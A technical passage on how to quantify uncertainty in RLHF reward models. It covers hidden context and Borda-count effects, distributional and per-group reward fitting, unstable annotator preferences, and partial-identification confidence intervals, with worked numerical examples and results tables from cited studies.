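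A 60–40 split can arise because people belong to two fixed camps or because everyone wavers, each giving one answer 60% of the time and the other 40%. The developers have to ask each person twice to tell which is true. Members of fixed camps always repeat their answer, whereas people who waver repeat it only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If five people all repeat their answers, the developers can reject wavering at the 5% level, because the chance of this happening if everyone wavers is 0.52⁵, or 3.8%. The test assumes that people don't remember their first answer and repeat it for that reason.

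With more than two answers, the fitted gap between two of them also depends on the other answers in the data. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model, such as who is judging. They prove that, if the data cover all pairs equally, the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an answer to each of the others.

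Suppose the 60% rank the answers A-B-C, and the 40% rank them B-C-A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

With C in the data, the Bradley–Terry model puts B ahead of A by 0.31, although 60% of people prefer A to B. Without C, it puts A ahead by 0.41. More labels only make each estimate more precise. With enough labels, a test of fit would reject the model fitted to all three answers.

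The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport. If the 60% pretend to prefer C to B, the average for B falls to 40% and A wins. A confidence set then covers what people report instead of what they prefer.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Suppose the 20% of users with low incomes gain 10 from the mention, while the other 80% find it slightly annoying and lose 1. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but the fitted reward for the mention is negative because 80% choose answers without it. If low-income students gained only 2, the average benefit would be −0.4, yet every comparison would come out the same way. The paper proves that, in general, even unlimited comparisons are not always enough to determine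 which answer has the higher average benefit.

One method fits a distribution of rewards to each answer. The spread of this distribution represents disagreement, so it does not vanish as data accumulate. A test of the method used a dataset in which half of the comparisons ask which answer is more helpful and the other half ask which is less harmful. The reward model had no information about which question the annotators had answered. One version of the method detected this hidden context. The text explained 89% of the variation in reward for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but only 53% for the combined data.

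They also used prompts that people had written to trick chatbots, and checked whether the reward models gave higher scores to harmful answers. The figures for the fitted distribution come from a second version of the method.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful answer | Picks more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single reward | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
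| Single reward | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, without caution | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring each answer by the lowest 1% of its distribution roughly halved the rate compared with the single reward, but made answers slightly less helpful. This applies pessimism to annotator disagreement rather than to sampling error. The 1% is a share of the fitted distribution and may not match any share of real annotators.

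### Separate sets for each group

If developers know which group each annotator belongs to, they can fit a reward function and a confidence set for each group. In the 60–40 example with 100 people, the 95% set for the first camp contains every gap above 3.43, the set for the second contains every gap below −3.01, and neither contains 0.41. Developers have to define the groups by something other than the answers, because sorting 100 wavering people by what they happened to choose would give exactly the same two sets.

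*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, warns that ignoring differences between annotators can bias the estimated rewards and produce models that serve the intended population poorly. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves that a single reward function cannot align a model with diverse preferences. It instead fits one reward function per group and trains the model to maximize the reward of the worst-off group.

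This worst case is taken over groups, so the size of the set depends on which groups the developers include, not on a sample risk α. It also requires comparing rewards between groups, and people's choices don't determine how to do that. Suppose the first camp gives A, C and B rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the second gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. With these rewards, the compromise C has the best worst case. But adding 1 to all the second camp's rewards changes none of its choices, and then A has the best worst case. Measuring gains from a common baseline doesn't solve the problem, because when the camps are opposed, any move away from the baseline harms one of them. Whichever answer the developers chose as the baseline then has the best worst case.

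If a minority supplies 1% of the data, its confidence set is about ten times as wide as one from the whole dataset. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) therefore assumes that all groups care about the same few traits, such as correctness or brevity, but give them different weights, so the whole dataset can help identify the traits.

If a group has supplied no comparisons, its weights are completely unknown, no matter how well the developers know the traits. Mukherjee and colleagues' claim that every group's set shrinks with the size of the whole dataset, however small the group, therefore cannot hold in general. The approach can still help, because estimating a few weights takes less data than estimating a complete reward function.

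The experiments used simulated groups and assumed that membership was known. In a film-review task, the majority wanted short texts and the minority wanted texts that were mainly positive but also short. In a mathematics task, the majority mostly wanted brevity and the minority detailed step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the average score by the minority's standards.

| Minority share | Reviews, separate rewards | Reviews, shared traits | Mathematics, separate rewards | Mathematics, shared traits |
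|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| Training on the true rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

Sharing traits helped most when the minority was small. In mathematics, separate rewards did better once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the two groups had less in common. The experiments evaluated the trained models, but not whether the confidence sets contained each group's true rewards.

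### Asking the same people again

Identifying either fixed camps or reflected judgements requires asking people more than once, and their answers can be surprisingly unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that one annotator rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Identical instructions for sabotaging a reactor's safety systems received 100 under one phrasing and 0 under another. Removing only the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for nearly one prompt in five. The paper suggests that people often have no preference until they are asked. In those cases, a confidence set covers only the answers to that question in that wording.

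Strong preferences seem to be more stable than weak ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. Their "slightly better" judgements were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test their models. Discarding weak preferences makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the pairs on which a value set should be widest.

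In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers swapped annotators' recorded preferences, and the annotators did not notice. Training reward models on the unstable labels had no visible effect on the standard measures of quality, so developers who look only at those measures would have no reason to widen their uncertainty sets.

Two studies asked people to choose between patients who need a kidney transplant. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), 30 people in one experiment and 82 in another made these choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with some scenarios repeated in every session. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) presented the same six scenarios twice in each session, which helps to distinguish noise from changes in people's views. If people switch answers as often within a session as between sessions, noise is enough to explain the switching. More switching between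 sessions suggests that their views have changed.

These retests measure whether answers are stable, but a person might still give a different answer after reflection. *Aligning to Illusions* recommends protocols in which people must state their criteria before they answer. Researchers could isolate the effect of such a protocol by randomly assigning half of the participants to it and asking the other half just to answer again. If 30 of 100 people switch after the protocol and 15 of 100 switch without it, the difference is 15 percentage points with a standard error of 5.8. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large.

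With such data, developers could calibrate a set for the second target directly. Suppose 99 people rate an answer from 0 to 10, complete the protocol and rate it again. At ε = 10%, the conformal rule takes the 90th smallest change. If that is 2 points, a new person who starts at 7 will end up between 5 and 9 with probability at least 90%, averaged over people and samples. This guarantee requires only that the new person be exchangeable with the other 99, so it holds whether or not the protocol improves anyone's judgement.

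### A bias that more labels do not remove

To estimate a value that doesn't depend on annotators' judgement, the developers need to assume a limit on how far those judgements can be off. Suppose 60% of a very large sample prefer A, and a bias, such as one related to answer length, may have shifted this share by up to 10 percentage points in either direction. Without the bias, the share would be between 50% and 70%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap then lies between 0 and ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, and collecting more labels would not narrow this range.

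Economists call such a quantity partially identified. The data and assumptions narrow it to a range, called the identification region, but not to a single value. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) credits Charles Manski with pioneering the approach in 1989. Before Manski, researchers usually looked for assumptions strong enough to give a single value and treated anything less as uninformative. The survey also stresses that identification problems differ fundamentally from the problems of a finite sample.

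*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the term feasible set for all the reward functions that fit the feedback equally well. The standard approach in reward learning is also to shrink this set, by collecting more feedback or adding assumptions until almost only the target reward function remains. But the extra feedback may not exist, and the assumptions may be too strong.

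Missing answers are the classic example of uncertainty that a larger sample doesn't reduce. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete data, failed attention checks or other irregularities. Suppose 60% of the remaining 821 favored one type of response. If nobody knows what careful annotators would have said in the other 151 cases, the share among all 972 could be anywhere from 51% to 66%. With ten times as many judgements and the same removal rate, the range would be just as wide.

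A finite sample adds sampling error at both ends of the range. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, distinguish between an interval that covers the entire range and one that needs to cover only the true value. The second can be shorter because, when the range is wide, the true value can be close to only one end, so only an error at that end matters. A 95% interval then extends 1.645 standard errors beyond each end instead of 1.96.

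Using 1.645 for every region would go wrong when the region is narrow. As its width approaches zero, errors on both sides matter and coverage falls to 90%. The interval would even be shorter for a value with a slight unknown bias than for one with no bias. Imbens and Manski therefore use the multiplier C that solves

Φ(C + width / standard error) − Φ(−C) = 1 − α

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. C rises from 1.645 for a wide region to 1.96 for a single point. With 100 annotators and a possible bias of 1 percentage point in either direction, it is 1.80.

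The table applies this to the 60–40 split, with a possible bias of 10 percentage points in either direction and α = 5%.

| Annotators | Gap if there is no bias | Gap with bias, true value | Gap with bias, entire region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 to 0.81 | −0.33 to 1.27 | −0.39 to 1.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 to 0.45 | −0.03 to 0.89 | −0.04 to 0.89 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.40 to 0.41 | 0.00 to 0.85 | 0.00 to 0.85 |
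| Unlimited | 0.41 | 0 to 0.85 | 0 to 0.85 |

With 100 annotators, better data would still narrow the set considerably. Beyond 10,000, almost all the remaining width comes from the possible bias, so paying for more labels of the same kind wastes money. The interval for the true value is enough if only a single gap matters. If the developers want to protect against every gap that the data and the bias limit allow, they need the interval for the entire region.

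A reward function involves many gaps at once. *Uniform Confidence Bands for Infinite-Dimensional Partially Identified Parameters* (2026) extends Imbens and Manski's idea from single numbers to functions and distributions.

Estimated limits can also contradict each other. One set of comparisons may imply that at least 62% prefer A and another that at most 58% do, so no share satisfies both. Stoye (2020), in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters*, proposes an interval that avoids this problem. In most cases, a 95% interval combines a 90% interval for the region with a 95% interval for a compromise value that is still defined when the limits conflict. Developers then always have a set to optimize over, whereas the region for cyclic preferences is empty. They should still investigate why the limits conflict.

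The limit of 10 percentage points matters more than the number of labels. With a limit of 5 points, the gap would be between 0.20 and 0.62, and A would be clearly ahead. With 15 points, the range would include negative gaps. Developers who are unsure about the limit can report the largest bias at which their conclusion still holds, which here is just under 10 points.

A different experiment can narrow the range: developers could show annotators a long and a short version of the same content and measure how often they pick the long one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists the tendency to find longer answers more helpful among the common errors in preference data, and recommends evaluations that control for length. But it also notes that one user may want the detail that another finds too verbose, so developers still have to decide how much of the measured effect is an error.
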